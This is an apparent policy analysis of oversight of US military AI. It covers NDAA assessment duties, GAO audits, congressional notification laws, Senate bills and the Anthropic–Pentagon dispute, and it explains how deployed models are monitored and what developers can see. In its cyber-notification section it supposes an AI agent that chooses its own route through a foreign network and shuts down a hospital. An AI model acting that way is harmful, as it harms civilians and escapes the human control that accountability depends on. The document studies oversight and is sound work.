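A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum without Congress, as Trump did with NSM-25, but repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. An inventory or assessment duty is therefore harder to remove if Congress puts it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes every year. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, contains one such duty for the Pentagon and another for the intelligence agencies.

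Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the framework must contain performance standards, development documentation, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models. If it works, this process would produce much of the information an inventory needs, because a unit would have to describe a use to get it approved.

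| Deadline | Step under section 1533 |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The department sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | It names leads for specialised areas |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The department finishes assessing its major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team dissolves |

The department must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of the main milestones, but the assessments are internal. The schedule is slow for this technology. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so by January 2028 the department may well be using a framework written for older models to assess ones that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

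The duty to assess also covers only "major" systems, which the law defines as those with at least 500 users a year within the department. The definition excludes systems used only for research, development or testing and not deployed in operations. GenAI.mil and Maven easily pass the threshold. But the department would not have to assess, under this section, a model that 40 analysts in a special operations unit use to pick out individuals for raids. Such a model could affect more lives than a chatbot that half a million people use to make slides.

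The number of users is a poor measure of risk for AI in particular, because one purpose of the technology is to let fewer people do the same work. In the exercises that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied in 2024, Maven let about 20 people match a far larger targeting cell. If a unit ran its own software of that kind, its success would reduce the number of users and could put the system below the threshold. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that the exclusions may cover the highest-stakes and hardest-to-monitor cases. They accept that the law needs a threshold and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess the systems below it. A better threshold might also consider the system's purpose, so that any system that nominates human targets counts as major even if only five people use it.

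Counting systems instead of uses is also a problem because one assessment of a general model could stand for thousands of different uses, including many the assessors never considered. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) anticipated that shared, multi-purpose AI would take over work that had needed many separate tools. The Framework's inventory had the advantage of listing uses. Section 1533 requires the team to base levels of assessment on the risk of the final use, which could solve the problem, but Congress did not define what that means.

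Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track how its AI systems perform, whether bought or built in-house. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes the qualities that an agency must track: "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". Section 6603 requires risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. An agency that complied fully would know more about its systems than the White House would have learned from an inventory entry under the old Framework. But an agency may keep an excellent record of a model's failures without reporting them, if no one asks to see it. Several of the eight qualities are also so vague that two agencies could measure quite different things.

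Kraus also doubts that the Pentagon will carry out section 1533 as cautiously as the text suggests. The officials who write the assessment framework work under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a board to remove whatever slows AI down.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The best evidence on how well internal oversight works comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The CDAO provides guidance and policy, and the military services and defence agencies do most of the work.

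The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The posts date from 2023 and included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO's auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. The CDAO had also moved down the hierarchy. GAO notes that its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the office came under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

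The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.

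The department's own count of its AI uses stood at 378 in February 2026, more than a year after the CDAO's statement described the initial list. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, officials had compiled the figure from available data, were seeking more information and thought the real number was probably higher. Deciding what counts as one use may be hard in a department of this size, particularly when staff can build their own assistants on GenAI.mil. Still, the inventory was incomplete when US forces went to war with Iran at the end of February.

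GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI use. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. But an office can hardly report a system's errors to its superiors, even on a good form, if it doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the system.

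The services have their own staff to check every use, so this was never the job of the three people in the Responsible AI Division. The vacancies matter more for what happens to reports after they arrive, when somebody at the centre has to notice a missing entry, compare two units' results or question a weak risk assessment. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. Auditors found a similar weakness in the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which oversees tests of whether weapons work as they should. After a directive from the Secretary of Defense in May 2025, the office lost many of the civilians who assess individual weapons programmes, and GAO warned that it would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued.

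### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its internal procedure in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936) in November 2024. The ministry's main organisations must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks, and more serious risks need approval at a higher level, up to ministers.

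The rules in both JSP 936 and the Framework are public, but most of the information produced under them stays inside government. Under the Framework, the Department of Defense sent information to the president's national security adviser, who does not run the department and could in principle take a more detached view. The British procedure mostly keeps information within the ministry. However, ministers have to answer questions in Parliament, so a minister who has approved a risky system can at least be asked about it, even if the reply is that the matter is secret.

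### What an inventory can do when nobody outside sees it

A complete internal inventory would help most when several agencies use the same model. Suppose again that an army targeting cell finds that its model confuses people with similar names. An official with a list of every agency running that model could warn the others within a day, without revealing anything to an enemy. The inventory would have to name each model and its version, which the Framework did not require, and units would have to report faults as well as uses.

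An inventory also creates a record before anything goes wrong. If investigators later examine a strike on the wrong building, they can check which risks the unit had identified and whether anyone had waived a test. Knowing this might make officers more careful, even if no outsider ever reads the entry. The inventory works this way only if the record survives and investigators can access it.

Nobody can tell from an internal inventory alone whether it is complete. The people who compile it depend on units to report their own uses, and a unit with a risky or embarrassing system has the least reason to do so. Public lists have this problem too. When GAO reviewed civilian agencies' AI inventories and related duties, it made recommendations to 19 agencies, including that some plan properly for annual updates. Anyone could read those lists and point out a missing tool, but nobody outside the Pentagon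 can do the same for its 378 uses.

The recipient's interests also matter. A national security adviser, unlike a journalist, can order an agency to stop using a system. But the adviser serves a president who wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster, so the adviser may see a long inventory as good news. An independent inspector inside the executive branch can partly address this problem. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness*, a public report with some passages redacted, examined how the CDAO governs and buys AI and made two recommendations.

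Internal reporting takes staff time, which is the usual objection to it, and NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". AI is reducing this burden. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses AI to help write the reports it owes Congress, and that Emil Michael says it has greatly shortened the work. Compiling a list of a few hundred uses should not slow down an army that processes billions of words a day with a language model. People still have to check the list, though, and the department had left seven of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division empty. The vacancies became public because a Senate committee had asked GAO to look into the matter.

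## Notifying legislatures of military AI use

Congress has passed laws that require the executive to report certain military and intelligence acts within a set time, without being asked, so it does not have to rely on auditors to find out what the armed forces are doing. Unlike an internal inventory, this kind of duty, called legislative notification, gives information to people outside the executive.

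The general notification laws do not mention AI, so whether Congress is told about a model depends on the kind of act it is used for, and sometimes on which part of the government carries out that act. A few newer duties specifically cover autonomous weapons.

### What starts each clock

In the table, "defence committees" means the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Duty | What starts the clock | When the report is due | Who receives it |
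|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The president approves a finding | Normally before the action begins | Intelligence committees |
| Sensitive military operation (10 U.S.C. 130f) | The operation takes place | Within 48 hours | Defence committees |
| Sensitive military cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 395) | The operation takes place | Within 48 hours | Defence committees |
| All significant cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 484) | A quarter ends | At the next quarterly briefing | Defence committees |
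| Waiver of the autonomous-weapons policy | The department issues the waiver | Within 30 days | Defence committees |
| Change to that policy | The department makes the change | Within 30 days | Defence committees |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | The calendar | Every year through 2029 | Defence committees |

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad in which the government means to hide its role. The president must approve it in a written finding and must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can restrict the first report to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the four party leaders in Congress and the senior member of each party on each committee. As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*,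 the full committees must still be "fully informed" within a limited period. Because the reporting duty starts with the finding, it is the only duty in the table that normally gives legislators a chance to object before an operation.

Section 130f requires notice within 48 hours of certain military operations, mainly missions to kill or capture specific individuals. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro appears to be one. But the duty is to report the raid, not the tools used in it, so a notice could be complete without mentioning Claude. The 48-hour report under the War Powers Resolution has the same limit. It is due after the president decides to send forces into hostilities, and it covers the reasons, the legal authority and the likely scope.

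For cyber operations, section 484 requires senior officials to brief the defence committees every quarter on all offensive and significant defensive operations of the previous quarter, including clandestine ones. The committees can't learn from a quarterly total what happened in one deployment. Suppose that US Cyber Command carries out 60 operations between January and March. In one of them, which a commander authorises on 5 January, an AI agent picks its own route through a foreign port's network and shuts down a hospital on the same servers. In April, officials tell the committees that 57 of the 60 operations succeeded, counting this one among the three failures. The committees can't tell from that total whether a person or a model chose the route, or who approved the agent's use. Adding that 12 operations used AI would hardly help, because the committees still wouldn't know whether this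 operation was one of the 12. Officials are free to describe individual operations, and members can ask about them, but a member would have to suspect a problem already to know what to ask about.

Malik and colleagues contrast this with section 130f, which requires notice within two days of a raid on one named person. A single briefing, by comparison, can cover three months of offensive cyber activity. They overstate the gap because they leave out section 395, which requires written notice within 48 hours of cyber operations that meet its tests of sensitivity, such as a substantial risk of collateral effects or political retaliation. The hospital case might well qualify. Still, the military would be the first to judge how sensitive the operation was, and the notice would come after the agent had finished.

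Which committee hears about an operation also depends on who runs it. If an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to sabotage a foreign network, the operation is probably a covert action, and the intelligence committees receive the finding. If Cyber Command does the same, the operation may count as a "traditional military activity", which the covert-action law exempts, and the report goes to the defence committees. Lawyers have argued for years about where the boundary lies. If both organisations use a model with a fault, each set of committees could therefore see only part of the evidence, which might not look alarming by itself.

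### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than it may sound. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

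Congress has attached a reporting duty to the directive in three successive defence laws. The law for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing, with reasons, after any change to the directive. The 2025 law requires the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 law added the 30-day notice of waivers, which must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the department can add a classified annex.

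The rule requiring an unclassified notice but allowing a classified annex is sensible. An unclassified notice isn't necessarily published, but members can discuss it in an open hearing, and the department can put details such as a weapon's range or weaknesses in the annex. Because the reason and the description must appear in the unclassified part, the department can't comply by putting everything in the annex.

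The 30-day deadline is long for a modern air campaign. The military could have used a weapon under a waiver for the first four weeks of the war with Iran before Congress heard of it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department does not have to tell the committees when a waiver lasts longer than expected. They suggest a further notice when a waiver is extended, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

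A bigger limit is that these duties apply only to autonomous weapons, so Maven would not appear in the annual report no matter how many strikes it supported.

The directive may also have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in memorandum NSPM-11, to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. If it has, the 2024 law entitles the defence committees to a briefing, so they should know even if the public does not. The update could also affect the waiver notices, because Congress tied them to a policy that the Pentagon writes. If the Pentagon narrows the list of weapons that need a review, it will need fewer waivers and will have to send fewer notices.

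A draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would expand the annual report to include an assessment of how the review and use of these weapons preserve human command responsibility. Congress would learn more about the Pentagon's reasoning, but still nothing about decision-support software.

### Five Senate bills

In May and June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI. Five would require reports or records of how the Pentagon uses AI, or set conditions that would produce such information.

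| Sponsor | Main duty or condition | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Notice of each new category of high-consequence AI; notice of incidents | 15 days before first deployment, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances; 7 days for incidents |
| Mark Kelly | Report on autonomous weapons; classified briefing on incident trends | Every six months |
| Adam Schiff | Records of each targeting decision; repository of failures | Continuous |
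| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Notice of intended use for weapons exempt from review | Before use, with a chance for Congress to object |
| Elissa Slotkin | Proof that an autonomous weapon errs no more often than a human | When the Secretary of Defense waives a ban |

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* comes closest to a usage-disclosure duty. Its "high-consequence" applications include software that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations, so it would cover the kind of work Maven does. The bill would require a notice to the two Armed Services committees that states the mission and, as appropriate, the kind of target, summarises the tests, describes the safeguards and identifies the people accountable for decisions. No current law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress all of this about a decision-support system.

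The exception for secrecy is narrow. A Secretary of Defense who invokes it has to explain the circumstances and can delay the notice by at most 17 days beyond what the normal rule allows. Many secret operations would be under way or over by then.

The bill's weakness is that it requires notice only at the "initial operational deployment of a category" of application. Once the committees had been notified of AI that recommends targets, the Pentagon could argue that it owed them no further notice when it replaced Claude with Grok or used the software in a new war. Systems already in use might never require notice, because their initial deployment is in the past. The bill would work better if it also required notice of a new model or a new type of mission.

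Gillibrand's bill also has an odd idea of an incident. Its list concentrates on security, such as thieves stealing a model or an enemy tampering with its training data, and on alarming behaviour by the model, such as deception. A strike on the wrong building after a false detection is not clearly on the list, although the Secretary could add it. (A later bipartisan bill on reports from large AI contractors, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, approaches the problem from the suppliers' side.)

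Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* handles this much better. Its repository would have to include cases where an AI system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so an analyst who caught a false detection in time would still report it. The bill is modeled on aviation safety reporting, and it protects operators from reprisals when they raise concerns about a system's reliability. These are good choices, because near misses are more common than disasters and the people who notice them are often junior.

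Congress would not see the repository itself, however. Twice a year, the committees would get a classified briefing on trends, systemic risks and corrective actions. This is the same problem as with quarterly cyber briefings, and a single wrong strike could disappear into a trend. Kelly's separate report on autonomous weapons would end six years after the law took effect. (Its heading promises "annual" reporting, but the text requires a report every six months after the first one.)

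Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would produce the most useful records for an investigation. It covers AI that prioritises or recommends targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves. For every such system, the Pentagon would have to keep records of the target data, the system's decision logic, what the operators did and which commander was accountable. The bill also counts the Intelligence, Armed Services and Judiciary committees of both chambers among the relevant committees, which could make oversight less divided. According to Just Security, it provides for continuous monitoring and a repository of incidents.

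The other two bills attach disclosure to exceptions. Under the Coons and Reed bill, as Just Security summarises it, some weapons could skip legal and other reviews on three conditions: the Secretary finds them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, a human supervises them continuously, and Congress does not object after hearing how the department intends to use them. A binding objection would probably have to be a law, since the Supreme Court ruled against simpler legislative vetoes in 1983. Slotkin's bill consists mostly of bans, but its waiver for autonomous weapons depends on proof about error rates. This would force the Pentagon to measure how often human operators make the same mistakes, a comparison that would be valuable for Maven too.

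Neither Gillibrand's notice nor Kelly's report would have to include the volume of use. A committee could learn that the Pentagon had deployed software to recommend targets without learning whether it recommended ten a week or a thousand a day. Just Security adds that few of the bills specifically require reports on civilian harm.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Bills like these are most likely to pass as part of the annual defence policy law, the NDAA. By July 2026, the House and Senate versions of the next NDAA both provided for a system to record AI incidents.

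Section 1647 of the Senate text would create a repository to document failures of autonomous weapons and military AI, and would sort these systems into two tiers of risk, each with its own level of human judgement. The Senate text also adopted Slotkin's bans and dropped the waiver, including its test of error rates. In the House, section 1502, which Representative Sara Jacobs championed, would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee listed the programme as section 1501, so section numbers are unreliable for tracking provisions between texts.

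Another of Jacobs's provisions, section 1524, might have had the largest effect on what Congress learns. It would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI, such as Maven, that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. If the expanded directive required a review of such systems and the department waived that review, the existing 30-day notice might apply to decision-support software without a new notification law.

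Congress would not necessarily learn much from these incident systems. A repository that only Pentagon staff can read is an internal report, with the same weaknesses as the department's AI inventory. Kelly's bill at least paired the repository with a briefing.

Outside groups were still pressing for such safeguards in the autumn, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated language based on the text it had reported in June and the text the House had passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has the same date. The two chambers had not settled everything, judging by the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences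 Remain* (2026).

Neither text was law as of 9 December 2026, and the House text did not yet have a bill number. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate repository, the House reporting programme or the wider directive survived the negotiations, and the Senate committee's announcement does not mention them. The opening titles of the House bill contain some provisions on AI and autonomy, including a pilot programme for data-security tools and requirements for uncrewed boats. Section 217 also creates a "test and evaluation repository", but its heading suggests a collection of test data rather than a log of failures in the field.

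The incident provisions may not have survived, even though both chambers had proposed something similar. Negotiators do remove provisions at this stage. On 9 December, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that provisions to integrate the US and Israeli militaries more closely had been dropped. For now, the duties in force are those in the table of clocks above.

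### A notice within 72 hours of authorisation

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed a duty that would start when someone authorises an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would cover systems that can begin an offensive operation without a person approving that particular attack, if the operation could affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

The government would have 72 hours from the authorisation to notify a legislative body cleared to see classified information. The notice would confirm that the government has established internally which unit deployed the system and who commanded the deployment. It would also confirm that someone has assessed proportionality, which in the laws of war means weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. It would describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The underlying evidence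 would stay with the executive, and the legislative body could publish a redacted summary.

A written notice of this kind is easy to fake, or at least to fill with stock phrases, so the legislative body would have the power to question in closed session the technical staff who did the internal review. The staff would have to explain whether they had looked at the authorisation record, what they had weighed in the proportionality assessment and who had approved it. Malik and colleagues expect officials to find it harder to keep a false account consistent over several rounds of questions than to write a hollow summary.

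This is plausible, but they know of no direct test of it in secret oversight, and they acknowledge a well-known argument against it. In a 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarms", in which others alert them. Legislators tend to prefer alarms because patrols take so much effort. The 72-hour notice is supposed to work as an alarm, alerting the committee when a patrol is worthwhile. But if every authorisation triggers a notice, the notices might not stay useful for long, and a committee with a small staff could question the reviewers in only a few cases.

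The historical cases behind the proposal support it less than Malik and colleagues suggest. They examine Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment; NotPetya, a Russian attack that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside US infrastructure. They find no democratic review before any of them. But a notification law would not have made Russia or China consult an independent legislature. For Stuxnet, a secret briefing to eight members of Congress might have left no public trace, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that no review took place. Stuxnet was also not an AI model in the modern sense, and there is little public evidence that Volt Typhoon depended on one.

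The design could still be useful outside cyber operations. For a targeting system, it would make more sense to require a notice for each deployment than for each strike, because no committee could read 2,000 notices in four days. The definition of what must be reported would also need to be wider, since a person formally approves each of Maven's targets.

### Committees that may not examine a live operation

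A notice like this needs a recipient who is legally allowed to read it. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They asked whether each body has a legal right to see secret material, can compel evidence, can meet in closed session, can publish findings and has a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations.

Five of the six bodies, all except India's defence committee, hold closed sessions and have a statutory basis for receiving secrets. But a general right to receive secrets does not include a right to details of a particular operation, and several of the laws that grant this right also contain an ongoing-operations exclusion, which bars the body from examining operations that are planned or under way. A notice within 72 hours of authorisation almost always concerns such an operation. Malik and colleagues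 conclude that at most one of the six, the pair of US intelligence committees (which they count as one body), could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert actions.

The exclusions differ a good deal:

- **Australia** has the most sweeping rule. Its intelligence committee may not review "particular operations that have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken", so even a finished operation is out of bounds.
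- **France** withholds both current operations and the instructions that public authorities have given about them. The authorisation is one of those instructions, and it is exactly what the notice would report.
- **The United Kingdom** allows its Intelligence and Security Committee to look at a particular operation if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is no longer part of anything ongoing. The head of the government therefore has a veto over scrutiny of that government.
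- **Germany** has a problem of jurisdiction. Its parliamentary control panel oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse to share information that belongs to the core of executive responsibility.

The British case is less clear than Malik and colleagues suggest. The same section of the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the committee consider an operational matter if the prime minister asks it to, or if the government provides the information voluntarily. A British government could therefore lawfully send a 72-hour notice, which would raise the count from one to two. But the committee has no right to demand the notice while an operation is running.

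The comparison also looks mostly at bodies that oversee intelligence services, while armies usually answer to defence committees or to parliament as a whole. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, which is a stronger power than a right to be notified. However, its approval covers the mission and not the software. Anyone who wants to extend the proposal to targeting systems would need to repeat the comparison for defence committees.

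To test their reading of the laws, Malik and colleagues gave the same task to three separate instances of a large language model. Each instance answered the five questions for all six bodies, plus a sixth about whether the body could receive material on a particular ongoing or proposed operation. The instances agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were unanimous on 30 of 36 answers. On the sixth question, all three answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany and no for the rest.

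Agreement among three copies of one model is weak evidence that the answers are right, because the copies have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. All three copies gave "no" for the United Kingdom, for example, although the provision on voluntary information points to "partly". The model's answers also matched the researchers' own exactly in only 53 percent of cases, though 94 percent were within one step. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise does not replace a second human coder and that German or French specialists might disagree with them.

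Agreement was lowest, at 0.24, on whether each body can compel evidence. The whole enforcement plan depends on this power, since a committee that can't make the reviewers testify gets only the written notice. According to the researchers, the German and Indian bodies lack the power and the French one has it only in part.

Malik and colleagues' suggested reform draws on Canada, which was not among the six. Canada's committee of parliamentarians on national security may review any national-security activity unless it is an ongoing operation and the minister decides that a review would harm national security. The minister must give the committee reasons, and the bar ends when the operation ends. The reform would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. The committee would receive the authorisation record within 72 hours despite any general exclusion, and the minister could postpone its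 review but not the notice.

Letting a minister postpone notification until an operation ends is a reasonable compromise, and it addresses the usual complaint that legislators will interfere with an operation in progress. It works better for a raid, which ends within hours, than for a targeting system, which an army may run continuously for years. A minister could describe that whole period as one ongoing operation, so the postponement would need a fixed limit, perhaps six months, after which the minister would have to give fresh reasons.

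### Ways around the trigger

An executive could also avoid the 72-hour duty without breaking it. In the basic version of the proposal, the duty applies once the government has established internally who commanded the deployment, so a government that never establishes this doesn't have to give notice or lie to anyone. Malik and colleagues call this the mechanism's "real vulnerability" and propose to attach the duty to the authorisation itself. This would remove the easiest way to avoid the duty, because a commander can hardly field a weapon that nobody has authorised.

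A ministry could get around the notification duty in other ways. It could issue one broad authorisation for a whole campaign, send one notice and then use the system thousands of times. It could label an operation defensive, a term broad enough that the US military has described operations inside foreign networks as "defending forward". Or it could have a person click "accept" before each attack, so that the system no longer counts as one that acts without approval, even if the click takes only a second.

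Better definitions would address some of these problems. A law could cover any system that selects or recommends targets, whether a person or the system fires the weapon, as Schiff's bill does. The bill also usefully requires a new review if an updated system's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ materially from those of the approved version. A notification law could adopt the same test, so that putting a different language model into a targeting system would start a new 72-hour period.

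## Disclosure through the companies that supply the models

When the military replaces one language model with another, the new model's supplier knows because it has to deliver the model. Legislators and the public could therefore learn about military AI from companies, without relying on the military to report on itself. How much they could learn depends on what the companies can see and are allowed to disclose.

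### What a supplier can see and tell

If a government office uses a model on the developer's own cloud, every prompt goes to the developer's computers. The developer can count the prompts and link them to an account. If the contract lets it scan or store the text, it can also infer much about what the office is doing. The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

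Armed forces often get a model through another company, such as a cloud provider or Palantir. The cloud provider knows how much storage and computing power the customer uses, and the company that built the surrounding software knows what the model does in it, but the model's developer may know neither.

Developers have the least visibility into how their models are used on classified networks. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from military contracts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Department of Defense's prompts. Once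 the model is deployed, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and outside cloud providers test each new version, and Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, because the government had accused it of keeping a back door. But the account is probably right, because the government had just as much reason to contest it and offered no evidence against it. Other suppliers may see more. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer" in February, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

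The table shows what a developer would probably know about the six items that a government could disclose.

| Item | Developer's own cloud | Another company's platform | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | Yes | Yes | Which version it delivered |
| Purpose | Often, from the prompts | What the platform company passes on | What the customer chooses to tell it |
| Volume of use | Yes | From invoices, if it charges by use | Perhaps from invoices |
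| Test results | Its own | Its own | Its own, plus any feedback |
| Waivers | No | No | No |
| Incidents | Strange outputs, but not their effects | If someone reports them | If someone reports them |

Even when a model runs on its developer's own cloud, the developer can see the text of requests and responses but not what happens afterwards. For example, it would not know from a request to rank 20 buildings by military value whether anyone bombed them.

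A supplier may also be barred from disclosing what it knows. US law makes it a crime to reveal classified information about communications intelligence, and companies with a security clearance must follow the government's rules for protecting classified information. A common clause in defence contracts bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval. When Anthropic would not say whether Claude was used in the Venezuela raid, outsiders could not tell whether it didn't know or wasn't allowed to answer. The general reports that developers publish under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't have to provide this information, since they need not mention any customer.

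### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see what the defence department did.

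For a long time the department did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the department insisted that it be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language be included in all the department's contracts for AI services.

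Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the designation implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied the company was essential to it.

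Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

The law that Hegseth cited in his letter to the company defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the department's reasons for thinking that Anthropic posed such a risk in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".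 He later said this referred to a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans.

Another of Michael's grounds, which matters more for disclosure, was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during active military operations. According to his later declaration, an Anthropic executive had commented on an operation to one of the department's software vendors. The record doesn't show what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. A supplier that cannot see how an army uses its model can find out only by asking, and the department treated the question as evidence of hostility, which other suppliers will have noticed.

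Congress heard about the designation because the statute requires the Secretary to notify the relevant committees when he excludes a supplier this way, but no general rule requires him to notify them when the military starts using a supplier's model.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the Washington case concerns 41 U.S.C. 4713, a supply-chain law of 2018, and the San Francisco case concerns the older 10 U.S.C. 3252. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single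 private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

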